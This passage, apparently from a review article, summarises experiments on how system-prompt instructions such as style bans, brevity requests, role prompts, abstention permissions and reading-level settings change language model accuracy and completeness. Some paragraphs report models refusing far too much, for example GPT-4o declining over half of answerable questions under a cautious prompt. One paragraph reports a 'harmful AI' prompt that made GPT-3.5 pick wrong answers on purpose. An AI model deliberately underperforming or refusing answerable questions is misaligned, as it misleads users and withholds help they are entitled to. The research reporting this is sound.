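Claude Haiku did not rate the expert-role answers higher for accuracy, so a professional tone didn't raise all its scores. Its depth scores are more doubtful, as are the higher science scores that Hu and colleagues' judge gave to expert roles. The loss of clarity is easier to believe, because a judge that favours expert prose would tend to understate it.

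### Style rules that cost content

System prompts often contain rules about wording and layout, such as a ban on bullet points. These rules can also remove much of an answer's substance.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, added one of eight rules to each of 40 questions on subjects such as vaccines and encryption. The rules banned:

- commas
- colons
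- semicolons
- lists of any kind
- the word "the"
- connecting words such as "however" and "therefore"
- commas and colons together
- commas and lists together

The experiment used seven instruction-tuned models, which are fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the base versions of three of them, which are not. GPT-4o compared answers written with and without the rule and scored each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness.

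| Model | Change in score, instruction-tuned | Change in score, base |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −17.4% | −11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −25.9% | −8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −48.1% | +7% |

The percentages are relative, so Llama's 25.9% is a fall from 8.9 points to 6.6. The other four instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, lost between 31% and 38%, so greater size did not prevent these losses.

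A rule about wording can make an answer much shorter. In one example, Qwen was asked how vaccines work and wrote 402 words in seven numbered steps. When told not to use "the", it wrote a single paragraph of 55 words.

Ten evaluators with scientific or technical training also compared the answers, without knowing which had followed a rule. They rated the rule-following answers less comprehensive by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen, the same order as in GPT-4o's ratings. They also rated those answers less correct, by 6%, 11% and 22% respectively. A judge's preference for long answers therefore can't be the only reason for the loss.

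The comparison with base models is less conclusive because their unrestricted answers scored only about 6, against 8 or 9 for the tuned models, so their scores had less room to fall. The base models also had no training in following instructions and may often have ignored the rule. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning ties good answers to a few familiar wording patterns, and that a model gives a minimal answer when a rule blocks those patterns. Their results are consistent with this but don't rule out the two simpler explanations.

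They also report that answers written under a rule kept only 49.8% of the facts in the unrestricted answers, as counted by GPT-4o. This figure probably overstates the loss, because two unrestricted answers to the same question would also contain different facts. When Mistral had to avoid lists, for example, its answers kept only 59% of the original facts, even though they were 5% longer and scored almost as well for comprehensiveness. Comparing two unrestricted answers would show how much of the 50% loss is ordinary variation.

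Few deployers would ban commas, but Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tested four rules that a company might well use:

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| No opening pleasantries | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Hedged language | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Plain language | −33.1% | −50.1% |

A rule against openings like "Certainly!" cut the average length of Qwen's answers from 448 words to 113. The plain-language result is harder to interpret because a simpler explanation may be meant to leave out detail. In all four models with detailed results, a ban on lists lowered scores the least of the eight wording rules, by 3–18%.

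These rules were in the user's message, so they might work somewhat differently in a system prompt. But in *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) compared neutral system prompts with ones requesting brevity in 17 general models. Asking for brevity made 11 of them significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%.

Some of their questions came from satirical news, including one that asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won an election. A good answer has to explain that no such plan exists, and an instruction to answer in a few words leaves little room for that. The instruction may also imply that a short, direct answer exists. A limit on length can therefore make answers less reliable as well as shallower.

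### Separating the answer from its format

Rules that require a machine-readable format have smaller effects, and may not reduce accuracy in newer commercial models. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten general models to answer in formats such as JSON, which software can read, or LaTeX, which scientists use for typesetting. On mathematics, science and logic questions, the format instruction alone lowered the average accuracy of six open models by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points, while three newer commercial models gained 1.2 to 2.5 points.

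Other evidence suggests that format often does little harm. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. But these results don't cover bans on words or punctuation, which lowered the commercial GPT-4o mini's comprehensiveness score by 31%. The experiment that tested these bans included none of today's leading models, which may be less affected.

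Having a model answer first and apply the format rule afterwards avoids much of the loss of length and accuracy. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had models answer freely, then rewrite the answer without commas or without "the". Llama kept 96% of its original length, compared with 49% when it answered and followed the rule in a single step. Mistral kept 91% instead of 52%, and Qwen 59% instead of 13%. This test used only ten questions and measured length, not content. Lee and colleagues found that a separate formatting step also recovered most of the accuracy lost to format rules.

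The second step requires an extra call to the model, but some rules can be enforced without one. For example, ordinary software can delete "Certainly!" from the start of an answer, so the prompt doesn't need a rule against it.

A deployer who scores answers one at a time can miss the loss, because a short answer can look complete until it is compared with a fuller one. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, Llama's scores fell by 3.5% when the answers were rated separately and by 23.4% when they were rated together. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the instructions for the paired test asked about comprehensiveness and told the judge to use the whole scale.

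### What changes inside the model

Rewriting succeeded, which shows that the models could follow the rules without losing so much content. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that the failure happens in planning, before the model writes its first word. In five instruction-tuned models, a linear formula based on internal activity at the end of the prompt explained 51–94% of the variation in the length of the answer that followed.

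That is weaker evidence of planning than it seems. Two thirds of the prompts in this test contained a ban, and the answers to those prompts were much shorter, so a formula based only on whether a prompt contained a ban would predict length fairly well.

Usama and Chang used centered kernel alignment (CKA) to find that roles change about half of a model's layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. CKA compares these lists for the same question with and without a system prompt, and measures how well the pattern of similarities between tokens is preserved. A score of 1 means the pattern is identical, even if all the numbers have been rotated or rescaled together, and 0 means the patterns have nothing in common.

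A layer counted as altered if its average CKA over 100 questions fell below 0.95. Across the 14 smaller models of the 17 studied, role prompts altered an average of 50.3% of layers, format prompts 44.5% and domain prompts 26.2%.

The names of these groups are misleading for anyone writing a technical prompt. The "role" group included a Shakespearean actor, a grumpy old man, a kindergarten teacher and a programmer told to write only code, while the cardiologist, constitutional lawyer and physics professor were in the "domain" group. The "domain" figure of 26.2% therefore best describes a professional role, though it varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 24.5 points.

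Among the role prompts, the actor prompt, which required iambic pentameter, altered 61.2% of layers, while the kindergarten teacher prompt altered 36.2%. This suggests that much of the internal change reflects an unusual manner of speaking. The percentages also depend on the cut-off. For the most affected model, the share of layers altered across all prompts was 54.5% at a cut-off of 0.90 and 81.8% at 0.99.

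Models with more altered layers also produced more varied text under different prompts (rank correlation of 0.76 across the 17 models). Usama and Chang measured this variety with ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score that Jang and colleagues used for legal answers. Low overlap means the text changed, but not necessarily that it improved.

In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) tried to isolate the change that a professional role makes to a model's internal activity and use it in place of the prompt. They recorded the model's activity as it answered a question in a given role, subtracted its activity on the same question with no role, and averaged the differences over many questions. The result is a "role vector", a list of numbers that they could add to the model's activity while it wrote. The six roles included a mergers lawyer, a law professor and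 a cashier.

Adding a role's vector to Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of answers that fully expressed the role from 9.3% to 32.0%, as rated by a model judge that did not assess accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B, the largest gain was 7.0 percentage points, and it appeared only at a temperature of zero. The vectors were about as repeatable in Llama as in Qwen, and both models had clearly distinct vectors for different roles. This suggests that a role can leave a stable trace in a model's activity that is not enough to change its answers.

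An ordinary role prompt worked at least as well as the vector in both models. On questions from the role's own field, 80.0% of Qwen's answers fully expressed the role with the prompt, compared with 55.6% with the vector. On questions from other fields, only 25.6% did so with the prompt. Combining the prompt with a weak vector added 5 to 8 points but made the answers slightly less coherent.

The role prompt's effect also faded during long conversations. The average score for role expression, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 2.37 in the first five turns to 2.19 in turns 26 to 30 on Qwen, and from 2.44 to 2.11 on Llama. Adding the vector did not reliably slow the decline. Tests that use only a model's first answer, including most of those above, may therefore overstate how much a role shapes later answers.

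## Asking for accuracy, caution or an admission of ignorance

Cosmosage's sample system prompt ends with "If you do not know, say you do not know", and LegalMidm's tells the model to express uncertainty when it is unsure. Neither team tested that sentence separately from the rest of its prompt. Deployers often stack several such requests as if they all meant "be reliable", but each one gives the model something different to do:

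| Instruction | What the model can do differently | Errors that may fall | Errors that may rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be accurate" | Reason for longer, add caveats | Careless slips | Needless hedging |
| "Check your work" | Go over a draft and revise it | Wrong sums, contradictions | Right answers changed to wrong ones |
| "Answer only from the supplied text" | Take claims from the text, not from memory | Invented or outdated facts | Mistakes copied from the text, silence where the text has a gap |
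| "Say when you do not know" | Decline to answer | Wrong answers | Right answers withheld |

The experiments below tested general models, so they are indirect evidence about specialised ones.

### Requests to be accurate and to check

A request for accuracy gives the model no facts about the subject, so if the model was already giving its best answer, the request can change only how long it reasons, how it words the answer and whether it answers. Kassis's long guide to scientific rigour, in effect a very thorough request for accuracy, barely changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy.

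Asking a model for bad answers works much better than asking it for accurate ones. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025), the system prompt "You are a harmful AI system" cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 87% to 32%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have used what it knew to pick wrong answers. A request for more right answers is harder to meet because the model may lack the knowledge it needs.

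Small gains from asking for accuracy are also hard to attribute to the meaning of the request, because tone can change performance too. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 1* that politeness sometimes raised a model's performance on a question and sometimes lowered it, but they couldn't predict which. In a Penn State study described in Fortune's *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, rude wording made GPT-4o more accurate, though the researchers thought more advanced models might ignore tone.

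*Spurious Prompts* (2026) searched for prompts that raised accuracy despite being unrelated to the task, using tests that included MedQA (medical exam questions) and GPQA (science questions). The prompts it found often beat general-purpose prompting methods. They were selected because they raised accuracy, so this doesn't mean that a random sentence would help. But someone who sees a two-point gain after adding "be accurate" should also try an irrelevant sentence of the same length, to check whether the gain depends on what the instruction says.

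Requests for truthfulness have a clearer effect when the model is allowed to decline. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that let the model say "I don't know", asked for its confidence and stated how many points each outcome was worth. They then added five principles, such as "Always tell the truth" and "Do not make assumptions without evidence". On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure facts, adding the principles reduced the share of questions GPT-5 mini attempted from 68% to 56%, and the share of attempted answers that were wrong from 42% to 36%.

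As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 29% to 20%, and right answers from about 39% to 36%. For most technical uses, the drop in wrong answers is worth the smaller drop in right ones. When Zong and colleagues made the model guess at the questions it had declined, its overall accuracy changed only modestly, so the principles mainly affected which questions it answered.

The instruction "Check your work" could do more than this, because a model may catch a mistake if it can write out a second pass before answering. Hu and colleagues' longest maths role told the model to double-check every operation, but they read its choice from the probabilities of the answer letters, so it had no chance to write out a check.

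The closest test is in Yin and colleagues' work on model judges. Warning Claude of a likely bias beforehand corrected more than twice as many errors as asking it to review its verdicts afterwards. Although judging answers is a different task from writing them, this suggests that prompts should specify, before the model answers, which error to look for ("confirm that both values use the same units").

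### Brevity and false premises

Some questions contain an error that the model should correct, rather than answering or saying "I don't know". If a user asks which section of a statute bans a practice that no statute bans, the model has to say that the practice isn't banned. For questions of this kind, Le Jeune and colleagues found that 11 of 17 general models resisted misinformation significantly less well when a system prompt asked for brevity.

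The test had 876 items in English, French and Spanish, based on satirical news and similar sources. The model received a brevity prompt, such as one asking for an answer "in a few words", on 446 items, and a neutral prompt or none on the other 430. Three model judges then voted on whether each answer presented the satirical claim as fact or accepted an invented premise.

With groups of that size, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 6 or 7 percentage points. The largest drops, up to 20%, are well outside that range. The six models without a significant effect, including GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 27B, could still have been slightly affected. All 17 models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be less affected.

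Le Jeune and colleagues work at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. Their colleague Dora (2025) adds in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* that a model told to be brief must either invent a short answer or reject the question, which can seem unhelpful. A lack of room for a rebuttal can't fully explain why models invent answers, because "No such law exists" takes only four words. A deployer who needs brevity could add an instruction to correct false premises at whatever length that takes, but Giskard's test didn't include such a prompt.

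### Answering only from a supplied text

An instruction to use only the supplied text is meant to stop the model from filling gaps from memory, but it can conflict with other instructions. Suppose a hospital's prompt also asks for complete, helpful answers, and the supplied leaflet gives only adult doses. If a user asks about a dose for a child, the model can't answer completely without going beyond the leaflet.

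Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dancing in Chains*, found a similar conflict in training. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small base model from 2023, to answer from supplied passages, and then fine-tuned it again on general instructions. After the second round, its score for following instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. On summaries and full-sentence answers, its faithfulness score, which measures how well the passage supports each sentence, fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

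The prompts for those tasks already told the model not to add information beyond the passages, but faithfulness still fell. Longer answers explain only part of the drop, because faithfulness also fell substantially in answers that were no longer than the reference. ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, fell only slightly, from 0.34 to 0.32, so a deployer who compared answers only with reference texts would have missed the problem.

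Training in the opposite order weakened instruction-following instead. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an early chat assistant, on passage-based tasks, its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. Mixing both kinds of data helped, and a further round of training helped more. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, automatic judges scored them for faithfulness and instruction-following, and the model trained on the best. With 8,000 such examples, faithfulness rose by up to 18.8% over the simple mixture, with no loss in instruction-following.

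These models are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the losses is mainly of historical interest. Shi and colleagues' 2026 experiments showed that half of the conflict persists, because training on short factual answers can still ruin a small assistant's ability to follow instructions. Those experiments don't show how faithful current models are to a source. A deployer can test that directly by supplying passages with the key fact removed and counting how often the model provides it anyway. Changing a fact in the passage also shows whether the model's answer comes from the text or from memory.

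### What permission to abstain costs

To judge an instruction to admit ignorance, we need three numbers. If a model attempts *A* of *N* questions and gets *C* right, they are related by

$$\frac{C}{N} = \frac{A}{N} \times \frac{C}{A}$$

where *C/N* is the share of all questions answered correctly, *A/N* the share attempted and *C/A* the accuracy among attempted answers. Any two of these give the third, but one alone can mislead badly. A model can raise *C/A* by answering only the easiest question, and it can raise *C/N* by guessing at everything.

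Zong and colleagues compared a plain prompt on PopQA with one that told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. They reported the share attempted and the error rate among attempted answers, from which the last two columns follow:

| Model and prompt | Attempted | Right, of attempted | Right, of all | Wrong, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, plain | 97.0% | 46.7% | 45.3% | 51.7% |
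| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" | 29.0% | 78.0% | 22.6% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, plain | 99.9% | 55.6% | 55.5% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "I don't know" | 70.4% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, plain | 96.3% | 31.7% | 30.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, "I don't know" | 0.2% | 87.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Llama with permission to abstain had the highest accuracy of the six conditions on the questions it attempted, but it attempted only about one in 500. This result is the most worrying for anyone who has copied the sentence permitting abstention into a specialised model's prompt, because Llama is the closest of the three models in size to most specialised models.

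GPT-5 mini lost half its right answers, but it avoided two wrong answers for each right one lost, and Gemini avoided nearly three. These are large improvements if errors are harmful. The same instruction has very different effects on different models.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had a less favourable result with GPT-4o. They gave it 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and it answered 63.7% correctly. They then added a fifth option for abstaining, warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one, and said it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

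Accuracy among attempted answers therefore rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If GPT-4o had withheld the same number of answers at random, it would have got about 27.6% of all questions right, so it was only slightly better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold. It lost about three right answers for every two errors it avoided. This prompt was more alarming than one that simply allows the model to say "I don't know", which may be why it did worse.

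A specialised model could also struggle to admit ignorance. Cosmosage learned from questions that another model had written from passages containing the answers, so its training data presumably included very few examples of "I don't know". A developer who wants a model to give that answer would do well to include unanswerable questions in the fine-tuning data.

### When an answer is worth giving

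The instruction "Say when you do not know" doesn't specify how sure the model should be before it answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose stating a confidence threshold in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that models guess partly because tests reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining, even when it has only a 10% chance of being right.

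Their instruction tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*, and announces the marking. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

$$E = p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

Since 1 − *t* is positive, answering beats abstaining exactly when *p* > *t*.

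If *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (Kalai and colleagues' text gives 2, which doesn't match their formula). For a model with a 60% chance of being right, the expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 90%, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6, so it should answer.

Deployers can use the same marking to choose between prompts once they have decided how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. With no penalty for errors, GPT-5 mini scores 45 points per 100 questions with the plain prompt in the table above and 23 with the "I don't know" prompt. With a penalty of 3 points per error, it scores about −110 with the plain prompt and about +3 with the "I don't know" prompt.

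### Whether models can obey a threshold

The rule works only if the model has a usable estimate of *p* and acts on it. The accuracy of that estimate varies a lot between models. Under Zong and colleagues' full prompt, stated confidence on attempted answers had a calibration error of about 15 points for GPT-5 mini, 31 for Gemini and 50 for Llama. Llama was right on only 48.5% of those answers, so an error that large suggests that its stated confidence was close to 100% nearly every time, in which case a 75% threshold would filter out very few answers.

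A model that can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones may still abstain too often. On a separate set of questions, GPT-4o's token probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues also told it to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. It abstained more as the threshold rose, but far too often for the thresholds it was given. In their fitted model, when GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%.

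Gemma 3 27B had the opposite problem under the same wording, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. A threshold instruction that works on one model may therefore need rewording for another.

They also showed that confidence directly affects abstention. Adding a pattern associated with high or low confidence to Gemma's internal activity moved its abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%. Accuracy among attempted answers moved only between 53.7% and 59.2%, so Gemma's confidence was a poor guide to whether its answers were correct.

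Stated penalties can have even less effect than stated thresholds. If a right answer earns α points, a wrong one loses β and abstaining earns γ, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Under Zong and colleagues' usual scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4, so a model should answer only when it is more than 70% confident. Raising the penalty to 100 raises that threshold to 99.4%, at which a rational test-taker would answer hardly anything. Yet GPT-5 mini's error rate among attempted answers stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 lowered the error rate to 28.5%, but GPT-5 mini should not have attempted any questions, because abstaining then earned more than a correct answer. The model seems to have treated the points as a general hint to be cautious.

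### Moving the decision out of the prompt

Software can apply a threshold when a model can't do so reliably. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B, a general model, on 2,000 trivia questions at thresholds of 65% and 85%. In the prompted version, the prompt included the threshold and two worked examples, and the model replied with a short answer or "IDK".

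In the filtered version, the prompt asked for the model's best short answer, and software discarded the roughly 10% of replies that were invalid or refusals to answer. For each remaining answer, a second query asked whether it was true. A formula fitted on 500 other questions then converted the probabilities of "True" and "False" into an estimate of *p*, and software showed the answer only if the estimate exceeded the threshold. A third version replaced the second query with a checker, a copy of the model trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong.

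| Method | Attempted | Wrong, of attempted | Right, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | 45.3% |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 15.6% |
| Trained checker | 30.9% | 14.5% | 26.4% |

A well-calibrated model that obeyed the prompt would have been wrong on fewer than 35% of its answers at the 65% threshold and fewer than 15% at the 85% threshold. Under Terven and colleagues' scoring, the prompted model did worse than a model that never answered. The trained checker gave many more right answers than the calibrated filter, with about the same number of wrong ones. At the 85% threshold, the filter let through only two answers in 2,000.

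The error rates are probably too high, because the program only accepted responses that matched a listed answer. A reviewer who checked 150 responses with help from ChatGPT found that 40 of the 62 the program had marked wrong were right. The sample was not representative, so it can't be used to correct the table, but the prompted model may have done considerably better than the 42.9% figure suggests. The checker still did better than the filter after the corrections.

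Training the model to respect thresholds was less successful. Terven and colleagues tried four variants of reinforcement learning, running each three times. Three variants tied the penalty for a wrong answer to the threshold in the prompt, and the fourth kept the penalty fixed. None of the changes showed a consistent benefit when the variants were compared. In two variants, including the one with the fixed penalty, raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions attempted by only about two percentage points. Marking errors can't explain why the drop was so small, because the share attempted doesn't depend on which answers were right.

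The checker took less than two hours to train, counting all three runs, but it did not transfer well to a second set of factual questions. There, 45.7% of the answers it released at the 65% threshold were wrong, as were 33.8% at the 85% threshold. Both sets contain short general-knowledge questions, and moving to case law or drug interactions would be a much bigger change. A deployer in a technical field would need to fit and test any checker of this kind on several hundred questions from that field, with expert-checked answers.

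## Telling the model who the reader is

A system prompt can also tell the model how much knowledge to assume in its reader. Cosmosage's sample prompt assumes a reader fluent in scientific terminology. Many deployers need a prompt that assumes less, because models often write above the level that patients or customers can comfortably follow. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), GPT-5's and Claude's default answers to medical questions scored at US school grades of 16.9 and 14.3, which is university level. Med-PaLM, Google's specialised medical model, wrote at about the same level as physicians.

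A deployer who wants simpler answers could write "You are new to medicine", "The reader is new to medicine" or "Use everyday words and short sentences". The first describes the model, the second describes the reader, and the third specifies the writing style.

"You are new to medicine" gives the model a novice's role, and a model that plays it well will leave things out or get them wrong. Roles of this kind tended to lower accuracy in the Wharton study. The other two instructions don't require the model to imitate ignorance.

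The instruction "The reader is new to medicine" lets the model use all its knowledge, but the model has to infer what a beginner needs. It may define terms and add examples, but it may also cut detail or omit a qualification that seems confusing.

The instruction "Use everyday words and short sentences" asks only for different wording, but following it can also change an answer's claims. Qualifications often sit in clauses that begin with "unless" or "provided that", which a model can easily drop when it shortens its sentences. A more familiar word can also have a different meaning, as when "heart attack" replaces "cardiac arrest", which is a different event. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that plain-language rules can also reduce detail.

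### What a reading grade measures

Most studies of plain-language answers score them with the Flesch–Kincaid grade:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level uses the same two ratios as the Flesch reading-ease formula, but a higher number means harder text. A 100-word passage with 4 sentences and 180 syllables has a grade of 0.39 × 25 + 11.8 × 1.8 − 15.59, or about 15.4, which is university level. A 100-word rewrite with 8 sentences and 140 syllables has a grade of 0.39 × 12.5 + 11.8 × 1.4 − 15.59, or about 5.8, which suits a child of about eleven. Shorter sentences and shorter words each account for about half of the drop.

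The formula ignores what words mean. It counts "flux" and "spin" as easy because they have one syllable. Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, add that abbreviations, numbers and unusual punctuation make the counts unstable, and that writers can manipulate the score. A low grade is therefore only weak evidence that readers will understand the text, and it doesn't show whether the text is true.

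Here is a constructed example. A technical answer might read:

> Metformin is a common treatment for hyperglycaemia in type 2 diabetes but is contraindicated at an estimated glomerular filtration rate below 30 mL/min/1.73 m².

A plain version could be:

> Metformin is a common drug for type 2 diabetes. It lowers blood sugar. Do not take it if your kidneys work very badly.

The plain version omits the exact threshold. A pharmacist would need that number, but leaving it out does little harm to a patient whose doctor reads the blood tests. Deleting the last sentence is much worse, because a patient with failing kidneys would not get the warning.

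The plain version has a grade of 4.8. Removing the warning raises the grade to 6.0, so this omission at least doesn't improve the score. But changing "Do not take it" to "You can take it" makes the advice dangerous and leaves the grade at exactly 4.8.

### What plain answers leave out

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *REPQA*, measured the reading grade of plain-language answers and checked them for missing content. They asked 25 models to answer 533 common health questions at a sixth-grade reading level and without medical jargon. GPT-4o mini then answered a multiple-choice question about the key facts, using the model's answer as its source. It would usually choose wrongly if that source had left out the relevant fact.

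Qiu and colleagues also tested three of the models with no reading-level instruction. The general model Qwen2.5-7B scored 85% with its ordinary answers and 74% with its plain ones. Its score fell most on requests for advice, such as how to quit smoking, from 85.5% to 69.8%. The biomedical model BioMistral-7B went from 72% to 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B, also a general model, hardly changed.

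One possible reason for the difference is that Qwen simplified too much. Its plain answers averaged between grades 3.6 and 5.0, depending on the type of question, while BioMistral's stayed between 6.2 and 7.2. But very simple sentences can keep the facts. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote at grades 3.1 to 4.7 and still scored 80% to 87%.

Models also often write above the requested grade. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote at grades 7.7 to 9.4 when asked for grade 6. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies, concludes that models reliably lower reading grades but have difficulty reaching a specified one. A deployer who writes "grade 6" in a system prompt should therefore measure the reading grade of the output.

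Qiu and colleagues also trained models directly to write at a lower reading grade and use fewer medical terms. After this training, one answer about cholesterol drugs identified statins by name but merged the other classes, such as fibrates and niacin, into one vague sentence. Such an answer can be entirely true but no help to a patient who can't take statins.

Newer and larger models seem to do better. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, November 2026) tested four general models on 400 eye-health questions taken from YouTube comments. In the most successful method, software calculated each question's reading ease and added an instruction to answer at the matching educational level. Model judges compared the answers with an ophthalmologist's reference answers.

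| Model | Accuracy, no level set | Accuracy, level set | Completeness (1–3), no level set | Completeness, level set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 100% | 99.75% | 2.91 | 2.80 |
| Gemini 3 | 98.75% | 98.25% | 2.91 | 2.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0% | 95.75% | 2.95 | 2.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 90.0% | 85.5% | 2.76 | 2.63 |

None of these falls in accuracy is statistically significant. But the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20b, the only small model, fell by a significant 6.25 percentage points when the prompt included the reading-ease formula and an instruction to work out the level itself.

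These results are less reassuring about omissions. The judges did not count a missing fact as an inaccuracy, and an answer could get full marks for completeness by addressing each of the user's questions, even if it left out a warning. The judges also agreed with the ophthalmologist less often on completeness (73% of the time) than on accuracy (90%). Only 160 of the 400 questions called for a simple answer, and for 113 of those the method specified a more advanced one, so the averages understate any harm from simplifying.

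Matching the reader's own style is also a doubtful way to set the level. YouTube comments often lack full stops, and the formula treats an unpunctuated comment as one long sentence. Some of those 113 "advanced" questions probably just lacked punctuation, and the people who asked them would have received harder answers than they needed. Asking the models to judge the level from the question also worked badly, because their estimates barely agreed with the formula. Gemini and Claude did, however, write consistently at whatever level they had chosen. If the deployer knows the audience, stating the level is safer than having the model infer it.

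Scores can miss omissions that specialists notice. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions*, an expert panel assessed leaflets on uncommon retinal conditions from three general chatbots. Asking for a seventh-grade reading level made no significant difference to the ratings for accuracy or completeness, and the experts complained much less about jargon. The omission they mentioned most often in the seventh-grade leaflets was long-term monitoring.

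### Human readers

The largest body of evidence from human readers concerns a slightly different task, in which a model rewrites a radiologist's report for the patient. The report supplies the facts, so the model needs to rely less on memory than when it answers a question.

Alabed and colleagues combined 38 studies with a total of 387 lay readers. Nearly all the studies used OpenAI's general models. On a scale from 1 to 5, lay readers rated their understanding of the original reports at 2.16 and of the models' rewritten versions at 4.04. The reading level fell by five or six grades, and for CT scans the average fell from 13.4 to 7.3. The rewritten reports were often longer because the models added definitions and explanations, so a plain answer shouldn't have to be short.

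About 7.2% of the rewritten reports stated something false, left out a finding or invented one. Two studies counted clinically significant errors separately and found them in 0.9% of reports. Most of the models were GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and doctors rated GPT-4's reports clearly more accurate, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

The readers' ratings are a poor safeguard against these errors because they measure whether people felt they understood, and a patient who reads a clear but false sentence will feel that too. Alabed and colleagues recommend testing comprehension directly, for example by asking readers questions about the report. Without such a test, a system's deployer knows that readers like the text but not whether they have learned the right thing from it.

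A good test would also score false and missing information separately. In *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports*, two radiology fellows rated 500 summaries on whether they contained anything inaccurate or misleading and, separately, on whether they kept everything the patient might need to act on. A single quality score might not show that a summary is accurate only because it says very little.

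### A friendly user who may not understand

The tests described so far used the prompt to set the reading level of the answer. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) instead used a system prompt to describe the user, and tested how well GPT-4o sticks to its answers. They asked it 700 multiple-choice questions, then challenged its answers over eight rounds with replies such as "Are you sure?" or a claim to be an expert who disagreed.

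After the first challenge, GPT-4o answered 74.7% of questions correctly with the default system prompt and 66.6% with a prompt describing a friendly user who "may not fully understand some content". Even if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval for the gap is about 3 to 13 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Along with the description, that prompt told GPT-4o to keep the answer "as simple as possible" and to begin by stating the correct answer in a fixed form of words, even if it disagreed or had doubts. Li and colleagues don't print the default prompt, so it isn't clear whether it also contained any of these instructions.

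A third prompt helps separate these effects because it contained the same two instructions but described a sceptical user who might try to provoke errors. Accuracy under this prompt was 71.3% after the first challenge and averaged 70.7% over all eight rounds, compared with averages of 71.3% for the default and 64.5% for the friendly user. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the description of the user, and the request for simplicity probably did little damage by itself, unless the warning about a sceptical user happened to offset it.

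That description still combines two traits, friendliness and limited understanding, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The accuracy figures for the different prompts also cover only answers given after a challenge. GPT-4o may have answered just as well at first and then given way more readily to a user described as friendly. In that case, a deployer whose users never argue with the model might not see the problem.

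A deployer can avoid part of this problem by describing what readers know but not what they are like, as in "Readers have no training in statistics." Li and colleagues' results are also a good reason to test a reader-level prompt with users who push back, as patients and students often do.

### When users describe themselves

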